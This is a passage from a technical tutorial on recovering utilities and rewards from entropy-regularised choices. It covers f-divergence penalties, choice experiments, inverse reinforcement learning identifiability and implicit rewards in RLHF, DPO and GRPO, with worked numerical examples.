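Several arguments favour relative entropy over other f-divergences, including McAlinn and Takanashi's requirement that unrelated choices stay independent. Polson and Zantedeschi argue that the others fail their requirement that forecasts score consistently when outcomes are grouped, though they add that this doesn't make other penalties invalid. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) replaces mutual information with f-divergences in rational inattention. Accuracy can then respond to rewards more slowly than under mutual information, as it did in Dean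 and Neligh's experiment.

The ranking by p/p0 holds for every f-divergence but not for every model of noisy choice. Suppose two options have utilities close to 0, with tiny independent noise, and a third averages −0.1 but has normal noise with a standard deviation of 10. The third option is the worst on average, but it is the best about half the time, and each of the others is the best about a quarter of the time. An observer who assumed a uniform prior and any f-divergence would rank the third option first.

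### Using several menus to identify the penalty

A single record fits every strictly convex f, but Fudenberg and colleagues show that choices from many menus can reveal the penalty. In their model, *additive perturbed utility*, the chooser maximises

Σ [p(s) u(s) − c(p(s))],

where the sum runs over the options on the menu and the cost function c is convex. The cost depends only on an option's probability, so the model has no separate prior. The first-order condition is

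c'(P(s|menu)) = u(s) + λ(menu).

Each probability therefore depends on one number for the option and one for the menu. If C has a higher probability than B in one menu, it must have a higher probability in every menu that contains both. Menus can also be ranked consistently by how strongly their options compete. If moving from one menu to another lowers the probability of one option they share, it must lower the probability of every other option they share. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a stronger condition, which rules out a broader class of cycles, is equivalent to the model when every option has positive probability.

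They also prove that if the set of options is rich enough to produce any combination of probabilities, choices fix the utility function up to its zero and unit. The cost function is then fixed too, apart from a matching change of scale and terms that don't affect choice. No real data set is that rich, but even removing C from the running example is informative. The entropy penalty predicts that the chooser will then take B 60 percent of the time. A cost proportional to p² predicts 55 percent, because the difference between the probabilities of A and B must stay at 0.1. A chi-square penalty with a uniform prior over the remaining options predicts 57.5 percent. (This prior changes with the number of options, which affects the chi-square penalty but cancels out for relative entropy.)

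Using the wrong cost function can make stable preferences appear to change. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, the cost is −log p, one option has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. With one alternative, the chooser takes the better option 62 percent of the time, so the log-odds in its favour are 0.48. With ten alternatives, the log-odds of the better option against any one alternative fall to 0.09. An observer who assumed an entropy penalty with a uniform prior and a constant β would conclude that the utility gap had shrunk by four fifths.

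Additive perturbed utility also implies that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. In Dean and Neligh's first experiment, adding an option did have this effect, which is evidence against every cost function of this kind. Fudenberg and colleagues mention more general versions that allow such increases by letting costs vary by option or menu.

Researchers can also estimate the penalty from data. In *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, Lin, Yin and Liu (2026) estimate a mixture of convex penalties together with the weights travellers give to each option's features. On Swissmetro, a set of travel-choice data, the learned penalties predicted held-out choices significantly better than the ordinary logit did. Penalties that allow zero probabilities make estimation harder, because the whole data set has a likelihood of zero if anyone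 chose an option with predicted probability zero. Lin and colleagues avoid this by instead minimising a measure of error that stays finite.

### Tests of the softmax with a prior

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested whether people fall back on a default when they have less time. Thirty participants solved visual puzzles by setting three colours, which gave eight possible answers, only one correct. They had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and didn't know in advance which limit applied. For each participant, Ortega and Stocker used the average frequency of each answer as the prior, and fitted one utility function per puzzle and one β per time limit.

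The model fitted well, with an average relative entropy of 0.035 bits between the observed and predicted choices. Without the prior, the error was 0.050 bits. Like the two-stakes method, this comparison tests whether part of the log-odds stays constant as β grows. The version with the prior has seven more parameters, and the error was measured on the same choices used for fitting, so some of the improvement may not reflect a real default.

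β rose with the time allowed, roughly in proportion to its logarithm, which supports interpreting it as a measure of deliberation. The recovered utilities, however, measure something other than how much participants wanted each answer. Everyone received $10 for completing the experiment, and the utilities peaked at the correct answer only for the four puzzles that participants had practised. A fifth puzzle was the most common one with its colours reversed, and its recovered utilities were comparatively flat. In this experiment, "utility" seems to measure how well people had learned which answer was right.

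In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018) studied a task in which they set the utility. Ten participants moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets, and a hit counted as 1 and a miss as 0. The researchers varied how quickly participants had to react and whether the targets were equally likely. With equally likely targets, tightening the time limit reduced the average reaction time from 202 to 154 milliseconds and the information that movements carried about the target from 1.56 to 1.42 bits. Participants still achieved more than 90 percent of the gain in hit rate possible with that much information.

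High efficiency is only weak evidence for an entropy penalty, because other choosers can come almost as close to the optimum. In the running example with doubled stakes, a chi-square chooser would be about 99 percent efficient, judged by the entropy model's utilities. The same caution applies to *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, where all participants performed close to the optimal trade-off between information and utility.

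When some targets were more likely than others, participants used less information but hit about as often. Schach and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that people kept processing the same amount of information, which would have made the hit rate nearly perfect. They also rejected the hypothesis that people didn't adapt at all, because movements towards frequent targets became more precise. But they couldn't tell whether people kept β constant or adjusted their effort to maintain their hit rate. If people adjust their effort this way, an observer cannot safely use a β measured in one setting to recover utilities in another.

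Evans and Prokopenko's study of the Sydney housing market is a weaker test of the softmax formula because they observed the returns on housing but not who decided to buy or sell. They inferred the decisions by assuming that traders respond to returns and that trading pushes returns back towards an average. They compared a uniform prior with priors based on earlier years and with extreme priors that put 99 percent on buying or on selling. The moderate priors usually fitted about equally well. In 2014 even the extreme selling prior explained 98 percent of the variation in returns, the same as the uniform prior. But it implied that traders were indifferent between buying and selling at a return of 10 percent, far outside the range of about ±2.5 percent that the model generally gave. Two priors that implied very different utilities therefore fitted the data equally well.

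### Scoring a proposed utility function

Instead of recovering a utility function, we can propose one and measure how well it predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. For a single choice among n options, the score is

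max over β of Σ p(s) [log q(s) − log(1/n)],

where q is the softmax distribution for the proposed utility with a uniform prior. The score is the average improvement in log probability over random guessing, using whichever β predicts best.

In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The proposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is ln 2, which reproduces the 80 percent exactly. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because β can be negative.

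Applied to the running example, the measure gives the following scores:

| Proposed utilities of A, B and C | Score for the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.405, 0.916 (recovered with a uniform prior) | 0.0690 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.0687 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.0025 |

The score easily rules out the idea that the chooser cares only about B, but it barely distinguishes equal gaps from the recovered ones. An observer would need about 7,000 independent choices to tell the first two rows apart. Because the baseline is uniform, the measure also counts habits as goals. A chooser that was indifferent between the states but had a default of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would get the same scores. If we used that default as both the baseline and the prior in q, the chooser's score would be zero for every proposed utility.

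MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the agents' moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to succeed. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the true one, the score stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true one.

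The search has to exclude some utility functions to be informative. If utility can depend directly on the agent's actions, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore restrict utility to chosen variables, such as the agent's position in the grid. The score can then be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing something the analyst left out.

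## When states are reached only through actions

So far the chooser has set the probability of each state directly. Most real choosers can only pick an action, and the state that follows depends partly on chance. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, one that leads to A with probability 0.9 and one that leads to A with probability 0.1. An observer sees A 70 percent of the time and wants to know how much better it is than B.

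If the chooser takes the first action with probability π, then 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.7, so π = 0.75 and the odds between the actions are 3 to 1. If the default over actions is even, the softmax formula makes the difference in their expected utilities ln 3/β. The first action makes A more likely by 0.8, so this difference equals 0.8 × (u(A) − u(B)). Therefore u(A) − u(B) = ln 3/(0.8β) ≈ 1.37/β. Applying the log-ratio formula to the state frequencies would give only ln(0.7/0.3)/β ≈ 0.85/β.

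No utility function can make A occur more than 90 percent of the time, because even the best available action leads to B one time in ten. As the target approaches this limit, the recovered utility gap grows without bound. At 89 percent it is 5.46/β, whereas the log ratio of the state probabilities would give only 2.09/β. Estimates near the limit are also sensitive to sampling error. If the true frequency is 89 percent, about one in six samples of 1,000 observations will show A at least 90 percent of the time, and no finite utility fits such a sample.

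The answer also depends on which actions are available. Adding a third action that leads to A half of the time would raise the gap implied by the same 70 percent from 1.37/β to 2.09/β. The chooser would take this action 27 percent of the time, so it would need a stronger preference for A to still reach A 70 percent of the time.

### Action entropy and state entropy

This calculation assumes that the chooser is penalised for departing from a default over *actions*. The penalty could instead apply to departures from a default over *states*, with the chooser still limited to what its actions can achieve. If that default is uniform, the log-ratio formula is correct again and the gap is 0.85/β. Because of the limit, the chooser always takes the first action once the gap exceeds ln 9/β, or about 2.20/β, so we can infer from a frequency of 90 percent only that the gap is at least that large.

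We can tell the two choosers apart by adding a copy of the first action, much as the red bus duplicated the blue one. Under the action penalty with a uniform default, the odds of taking an action that favours A double to 6 to 1, and A's frequency rises from 70 to 79 percent. Under the state penalty, A's frequency doesn't change.

An action penalty makes sense if departing from habit takes effort. A state penalty makes more sense for a designer who wants varied outcomes, since action entropy does not guarantee them. A machine that chooses at random among a hundred buttons has high action entropy, but the outcome never varies if every button does the same thing.

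### Choosing the next state directly

When choices follow one another, each state is also the starting point for the next choice. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes a class of such problems in which the original inverse formula still works. In state s, the chooser directly picks π(s'|s), the probability of moving to each next state s'. Without control, the system would follow its *passive dynamics*, p0(s'|s). In each state, the chooser receives a reward r(s) minus (1/β) times the relative entropy between π and p0. The chooser cannot make a transition that is impossible under the passive dynamics.

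Let v(s) be the *value* of a state, meaning the expected total of rewards minus penalties from there on, if the chooser acts optimally. Picking the next state is then the familiar forward problem with v in place of u:

π(s'|s) = p0(s'|s) exp(β v(s')) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ p0(s'|s) exp(β v(s')).

The best attainable value of this choice is (1/β) log Z(s), so

v(s) = r(s) + (1/β) log Z(s).

If we write z(s) = exp(β v(s)), the second equation becomes z(s) = exp(β r(s)) Σ p0(s'|s) z(s'), which is linear in z. Todorov calls these problems linearly solvable because solving one system of linear equations gives all the values.

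Inverting the solution takes two steps. First, log(π(s'|s)/p0(s'|s)) equals β v(s') minus a term that doesn't depend on s', so comparing next states gives the differences between their values. Second, r(s) = v(s) − (1/β) log Z(s) gives the rewards.

Suppose a mouse moves between a hall and a kitchen until it reaches its nest, where the trip ends. If it wandered aimlessly, it would be equally likely to go to the other room or to the nest. Instead, it goes from the hall to the kitchen 60 percent of the time and from the kitchen to the hall 20 percent of the time. Let β = 1 and let the nest have value 0. The value of the kitchen is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and that of the hall is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386.

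| Room | Value v | Z | Reward, v − log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.405 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Hall | −1.386 | 1.25 | −1.609 |

The mouse's reward for visiting the kitchen is 0.875, but the value of being there is only 0.405 higher than the value of being in the nest. What follows the visit offsets the other 0.470, including the risk of ending up in the hall and the effort of avoiding it. An observer who looked only at the log ratios would mistake values for rewards.

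Adding a constant to every value, including the nest's, changes the nest's reward but not the rewards of the two rooms. The rooms' rewards therefore have a fixed zero point, unlike the utilities in a single choice. This is because the mouse controls how long the trip lasts, and would take longer trips if every room gave 1 more unit of reward per visit.

### Testing the inversion

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, turned this inversion into an algorithm. It first estimates the values by maximum likelihood, then calculates the rewards from the formula. It needs only pairs of successive states, not whole trajectories or the actions taken. Once the passive dynamics are known, the likelihood depends only on how often the chooser entered and left each state.

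A real chooser can seldom select states as freely as the model assumes. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore tested the algorithm on data from ordinary decision problems, in which an agent crossed a grid with obstacles. Each action moved the agent to the intended neighbouring square with probability 0.9 and to another neighbour otherwise. They gave the algorithm the exact frequencies of the optimal agent's moves, so there was no sampling error. The inferred policy had an expected cost 6 percent above the optimum on a grid of size 9, and 0.3 percent above it on a grid of size 40. The recovered values were also close to the true ones. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the approximation will be as good on other problems.

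Todorov's model also ties the penalty for control to noise. In its continuous version, the chooser pushes on a system that random forces also push, and the penalty for a push is proportional to its square divided by the variance of the noise. The same push is therefore penalised less in a noisier system. This may suit a boat in choppy water, where small corrections are hard to distinguish from the effect of the waves, but it is less plausible for a motor whose fuel use doesn't depend on the noise.

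Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid modelling the dynamics. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that trains a logistic regression classifier to distinguish controlled transitions from uncontrolled ones, then uses its log-odds to estimate the log ratio of observed to passive dynamics. The observer still needs examples of uncontrolled behaviour.

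### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* in 2008 to fit probabilities to paths. The method finds the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the observed frequencies of states or features. Each path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the original paper, they did not say what decision problem, if any, a chooser with this distribution would be solving.

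To answer this question, Dvijotham and Todorov compared the formula with their own. The two agree if the passive dynamics are uniform, meaning that an uncontrolled system is equally likely to move to any neighbouring state. The method therefore inverts a linearly solvable problem with uniform passive dynamics. They consider this assumption especially doubtful for physical systems, which tend to move in particular directions when uncontrolled.

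The assumed passive dynamics can reverse the sign of an inferred reward. Suppose the hall slopes towards the kitchen, so that a mouse wandering at random would go there 80 percent of the time. The mouse actually goes there only 60 percent of the time, so it is resisting the slope. The same calculation now gives the kitchen a reward of −0.511, compared with 0.875 under uniform passive dynamics.

A common version of the formula contradicts itself when chance affects the result of each action. It multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the probabilities of the chance events along it, which raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as the probability of good actions. In the two-action example, each state has total weight (0.9 + 0.1) exp(βu), so the 70 percent frequency of A gives a utility gap of 0.85/β. But the same formula implies that the chooser takes the first action 66 percent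 of the time, which would produce A only 63 percent of the time. Ziebart's later version, *maximum causal entropy*, counts only the entropy of each action given what has happened so far, and gives the correct gap of 1.37/β in this example.

### Many rewards for one policy

In an ordinary decision process, a chooser in state s takes action a, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends on s and a. It multiplies a reward t steps later by γ^t, where γ is the *discount factor* and 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step it also receives 1/β times the entropy of its distribution over actions.

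To find the rewards that fit an observed policy π(a|s), we start with the value of taking an action and then continuing optimally:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')].

The choice of an action in state s is another softmax problem, with Q in place of utility, so π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − v(s))). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

(If the default over actions is not uniform, log π(a|s) becomes the log ratio of the policy to the default.) An observer who knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and β still doesn't know v. Cao and colleagues prove that *any* function v gives a reward that produces the observed policy. Substituting this reward into the definition of Q cancels the expected future value and leaves Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s), and a softmax of this over the actions is π again. With n states, the reward therefore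 has n free parameters.

Different choices of v can explain the same person's behaviour in very different ways. Suppose a freelancer wakes up either rested or tired. Working late makes her tired the next day, and going to bed early makes her rested. She works late on 80 percent of rested days and 40 percent of tired ones. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let D be the value of being rested minus the value of being tired. The reward for working late minus the reward for going to bed early is then ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.9D when she is rested and ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.9D when she is tired.

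| Assumed D | Advantage of working late, rested | Advantage of working late, tired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 1.39 |

In the first account, she dislikes working late when she is tired. In the second, she likes it however tired she is, but often goes to bed early for the sake of the next day. Her behaviour fits both accounts exactly.

The two accounts differ by what reinforcement learning researchers call *potential shaping*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, for any function Φ, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over a whole sequence of moves, each term γΦ(s') cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state. For the freelancer, going from D = 0 to D = 2 adds 2 to her reward on every rested day and subtracts 1.8 the evening before. A reward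 of 2 tomorrow is worth 1.8 today, so the two changes cancel and she has no reason to act differently.

The cancellation fails if her circumstances change, so a reward function can explain present behaviour perfectly and still give bad predictions. Suppose that, because of a new medicine, her condition tomorrow no longer depends on when she goes to bed. The first account predicts that she will go on working late on 80 and 40 percent of days, while the second predicts 96 and 80 percent.

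### Using a reference action

Economists found the same ambiguity in *dynamic discrete choice*, a theory in which people plan ahead and unobserved random tastes affect each decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard form of this theory, in which the random tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, is equivalent to entropy-regularised choice even for sequences of decisions. Results about identification therefore apply in both fields.

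Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's classical result, from 2002, uses a reference action whose reward is known in every state. Call the action a0. The reward formula for this one action can be rearranged as

v(s) = r(s,a0) − (1/β) log π(a0|s) + γ E[v(s') | s,a0].

Only v is unknown on the right side of the equation, and because γ is less than 1, exactly one function v satisfies the equation. The rewards of all the other actions follow from v. The analyst must also know the discount factor and the noise distribution.

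Suppose going to bed early has a reward of 0 whether the freelancer is rested or tired. Solving the equation gives D = ln 3, or about 1.10. Working late then has a reward of 2.38 when she is rested and 0.58 when she is tired, so she enjoys it in both conditions.

But this conclusion assumes that an early night is equally pleasant in both conditions, which is doubtful. If it is worth x more when she is tired, D falls to ln 3 − x. Once x exceeds about 0.65, the sign reverses and she prefers going to bed early when tired, even ignoring the next day. Economists often use an action such as "buy nothing" as the reference, which raises the same question of whether doing nothing is worth the same in every state.

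### Changing the horizon or the environment

An alternative is to observe choices under the same rewards but different conditions. Cao and colleagues can recover a reward up to a constant from two discount factors or two sufficiently different environments. If the freelancer ignored the future entirely, her choices would depend only on immediate rewards. She would work late on 80 and 40 percent of days if D = 0, and on 96 and 80 percent if D = 2. Observing her in this condition would therefore identify D. It would also test the model, because both log-odds of working late must differ from their D = 0 values by the same amount, which is 1.8 if D = 2.

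Two people with the same rewards and known, different discount factors are hard to find. Cao and colleagues also consider a chooser with a fixed final date, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues. If the rewards stay the same over time and the value of the final state is known, the shrinking time left can take the place of different discount factors. On her last evening, the freelancer has no later evenings to consider, so her choices reveal her immediate rewards. The method requires that her actions can lead to a sufficiently varied range of states. It would also give wrong results if the approaching end changed her tastes.

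The medicine that stops bedtime from affecting tiredness would work equally well as a second environment. It removes the only reason to consider the future when choosing between the two actions, so her choices again reveal her immediate rewards.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test of whether two sets of conditions differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The analyst builds a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors and calculates its rank, the number of independent equations it represents. With n states, the conditions differ enough exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler and depends on whether different actions lead to sufficiently different next states. The test can be misleading when the transition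 probabilities are estimated, because tiny errors can change the rank of a matrix.

Passing the test guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. Suppose D = 2 and we compare the freelancer's behaviour at γ = 0.9 with that of someone who has the same rewards but γ = 0.85. The second person works late on 81.2 percent of rested days instead of 80, and 41.8 percent of tired days instead of 40. Detecting the tired-day difference at two standard errors would take about 6,000 tired days of data from each person.

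Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards cannot be identified, however many choosers are observed, when the state includes something that changes independently of the chooser's actions and of everything else in the state, such as the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days leaves all choices the same, because nobody can make it rain more often. The unknown constant therefore doesn't affect predictions as long as the weather remains beyond anyone's control. Rolland and colleagues give general conditions under which a reward recovered from two environments correctly predicts behaviour in a third, even if it is not the true reward.

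### Rewards that depend only on the state

The ambiguity shrinks if we assume that rewards depend on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption can be tested. Under it, the freelancer gets the same immediate reward from working late as from going to bed early, so only their effects on the next day can matter. These effects are the same whether she is rested or tired, so the log-odds of working late should be the same in both conditions. They are 1.39 and −0.41, so no reward of this kind fits her behaviour. If she worked late on 14 percent of days in both conditions, such a reward would fit, with rested days worth 2 more than tired ones.

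Even when a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. Suppose a sailor spends alternate days in port and at sea but can choose which port to visit and which waters to fish. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every port and subtracting 10 from the reward of every fishing ground does not change the sailor's choices, because a loss of 10 tomorrow is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain of 9 today. The observer can therefore compare the rewards of different ports, or of different fishing grounds, but cannot compare a port's reward with a fishing ground's.

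Cao and colleagues call two states linked if they can both follow from the same state under some choice of actions. Two states also count as linked if each is linked to a third. If each action has only one possible result, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The same holds when results are uncertain, if the actions differ enough in their effects. In the sailor's case, no port is linked to a fishing ground.

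### Selecting one of the compatible rewards

Analysts who have only one policy and no reference action can still use a rule to choose among the rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* selects the reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the chooser visits each state and takes each action. Exactly one reward meets this criterion. The paper also shows that calculating this reward from an estimated policy does not greatly magnify the policy's errors, so the reward estimate converges as data accumulate.

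The rule's estimate may converge to a reward that the chooser does not have. For the freelancer, the rule gives D = −0.15, so the advantage of working late is 1.25 when she is rested and −0.54 when she is tired. If her true D is 2, the advantage when she is tired is 1.39. More data would make the estimate of −0.54 more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.39. The rule is useful for reporting results consistently, but it is not evidence that people's rewards are as small as possible.

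Restricting the form of the reward is a stronger assumption, and it can be more informative. For example, the reward might be a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and price, with unknown weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the squared error in the estimated weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences of choices. The error is measured so that combinations of weights with little effect on behaviour count for little. The data still cannot distinguish two sets of weights that lead to the same policy.

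*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because v can be chosen separately for every step. Its algorithm provably finds a reward with the fewest possible changes. It works backwards from the final step, extending each period of constant reward for as long as one reward can explain the policy. Minimising changes suits a person whose circumstances change abruptly, for example on starting a new job, but would misrepresent somebody whose tastes drift gradually.

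### Starting from a distribution over states

These methods require the policy. Often an observer sees only where the chooser ends up, or a designer can specify where a system should be but not what it should do to get there. In both cases the target is a distribution over states, as in the original inverse problem, but the chooser can now reach states only through actions.

Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann, in *Optimal Control and Inverse Optimal Control by Distribution Matching* (2016), combine the two kinds of entropy. Their chooser maximises the entropy of its actions minus a weight w times the relative entropy between the distribution of states it achieves and the target. The reward that leads to this behaviour is

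r(s) = w [log target(s) − log achieved(s)] + constant.

This resembles the original log-ratio formula, but the achieved distribution takes the place of the prior. The definition is therefore circular, because the reward depends on the achieved distribution, which depends on the policy, which depends on the reward. Arenz and colleagues solve this by repeatedly moving the reward part of the way toward the one the formula gives.

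For the two-action example with a target of 70 percent for A and β = 1, the solutions are:

| Weight w | Frequency of A | Reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 67.5% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 1.35 |
| Limit as w grows | 70% | 1.37 |

As the match improves, the difference between the two logarithms shrinks towards zero, but the growing weight offsets this, and the reward gap converges to the correct 1.37. If the target is 95 percent, which no policy can reach, the method still gives an answer for every w. The frequency of A approaches 90 percent, while the reward gap grows in proportion to w. So if the reward keeps growing as the designer raises the weight, the target may be out of reach.

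Arenz and colleagues tried the method on handwriting, using recorded pen movements as the target. An earlier method had ignored the pen's dynamics when recovering the reward, and the resulting controller was too stiff and kept the pen closer to the average path than the writers had. With the dynamics included, the spread of the simulated strokes matched the recordings. In another test, they trained a simulated four-jointed arm to insert its final link into a small hole. They specified target positions for its tip only after the first 150 of 200 time steps, which left its earlier path open.

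*State marginal matching*, which Lisa Lee and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves out the action entropy. A system learns to match its distribution of visited states to a target, with log target(s) − log achieved(s) as the reward. When the match is perfect, this reward is zero in every state, so a chooser that cared only about it would be indifferent between them. The reward therefore works as a training signal but does not represent the system's preferences. To get a fixed utility function, we can use log target(s) and treat the other term as a state-entropy bonus. In the two-action example this gives a gap of 0.85, the same as for a chooser penalised for departing from a default distribution over states.

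*f-IRL*, which Tianwei Ni and colleagues introduced in 2020, is also designed to recover a fixed reward. Their algorithm adjusts a reward function of the state until a chooser with an action-entropy bonus visits states in nearly the target proportions, as measured by one of the f-divergences. If the target is reachable, the choice of divergence doesn't affect which rewards count as solutions, because every such divergence is zero only at a perfect match. In the two-action example, all the divergences lead to 1.37. If the target is out of reach, the closest achievable match can depend on the divergence.

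A reward can match the state frequencies perfectly and still be misleading if rewards don't depend only on the state. The freelancer is tired on 57 percent of days. A state-only reward reproduces this figure if tired days are worth 0.32 more than rested ones. She would then work late on 57 percent of days, whether rested or tired. An observer who recorded only how often she was tired would conclude that she likes being tired. Her actions rule out that explanation, since she works late on 80 percent of rested days and 40 percent of tired ones.

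## Rewards recovered from language models

Developers can calculate the prior for a language model, whereas for most choosers so far it was estimated or assumed. A language model takes a *prompt*, such as a question, and produces an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so developers don't have to run the model thousands of times and count how often that answer appears.

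In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a *reward model* to their judgements. The developers then train the language model to earn high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of itself, the *reference model*. Let π_ref(y|x) be the reference model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the trained model's. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

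Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − (1/β) KL(π||π_ref),

so the ideal trained model is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x).

The reference model is the prior, and each prompt has its own partition function Z(x). (Papers in this field write β for the weight on the penalty, so their 0.1 is an inverse temperature of 10 here.)

### Direct preference optimisation

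In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues ran this formula backwards to simplify training. Solving for the reward, as Raheja and Pochhi do in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), gives

r(x,y) = (1/β) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + (1/β) log Z(x).

The first term is the *implicit reward*. The second depends only on the prompt, and calculating it directly would require summing over every possible answer.

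Comparing two answers to the same prompt doesn't require knowing log Z(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is a softmax over two options, people prefer answer y1 to answer y2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)))). Both rewards contain the same term, (1/β) log Z(x), so it cancels in the difference. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) puts the implicit rewards into this formula and adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, without a separate reward model.

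Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with the same probabilities as the states in an earlier example, and β = 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Trained model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.693 | 0.405 | −0.336 |

The implicit reward of A is 1.03 higher than that of C, so people should prefer A to C about 74 percent of the time. The trained model still produces C two and a half times as often as A, because C was much more probable than A under the reference model.

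The constant also cancels in longer rankings. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses implicit rewards to rank programs, where one program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. The probability that a program takes the next place is a softmax over the scores of the programs not yet ranked, so adding the same constant to all their scores leaves that probability unchanged.

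### Comparing rewards across prompts

Implicit rewards measure how good an answer is only relative to other answers to the same prompt. If every answer to one prompt is worth 10 and every answer to another is worth 0, the ideal trained model matches the reference model on both prompts, and all the implicit rewards are zero. For each prompt, the average of exp(β × implicit reward) under the reference model is 1, so the implicit rewards cannot all be positive, however good the answers are.

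If two answers to different prompts have implicit rewards of 2 and −1, the first may therefore be worse. A developer who selected the highest-scoring answers across different prompts would favour those whose probability rose most in training, which may not be the best.

An explicit reward model does not solve the problem if its training data contain only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Its scores do give an ordering across prompts, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, such data determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Fixing these constants would require comparisons between answers to different prompts, or the known reward of one answer to each prompt.

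### What the inversion assumes

The formula recovers the developers' reward function only if the trained model is exactly optimal and the reference model and β are correct.

A network with limited parameters may be unable to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats DPO as searching the rewards that the network can represent for the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. If none of these rewards is exactly right, collecting comparisons of different pairs will therefore change the recovered reward, even if people's preferences stay the same.

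The penalty used in training may also differ from relative entropy. Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that developers estimate the penalty from sampled answers and often clip extreme log ratios to stabilise training. Beyond the clipping threshold, the penalty per unit of probability stops rising, so the log ratio no longer measures reward.

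Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for tasks with checkable answers, standardises rewards within each prompt. It samples several answers, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives GRPO's objective, and inverting the version without clipping recovers the standardised reward rather than the original. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the recovered gap between them is 2 when the model was answering that prompt correctly half of the time, 3.3 when it was correct 10 percent of the time, and 10 when it was correct 1 percent of the time. Even the gaps are therefore not comparable across prompts. The paper's own method, f-GRPO, reweights the reference model according to whether an answer's reward was above the previous model's average, so how far above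 cannot be recovered from its log ratios.

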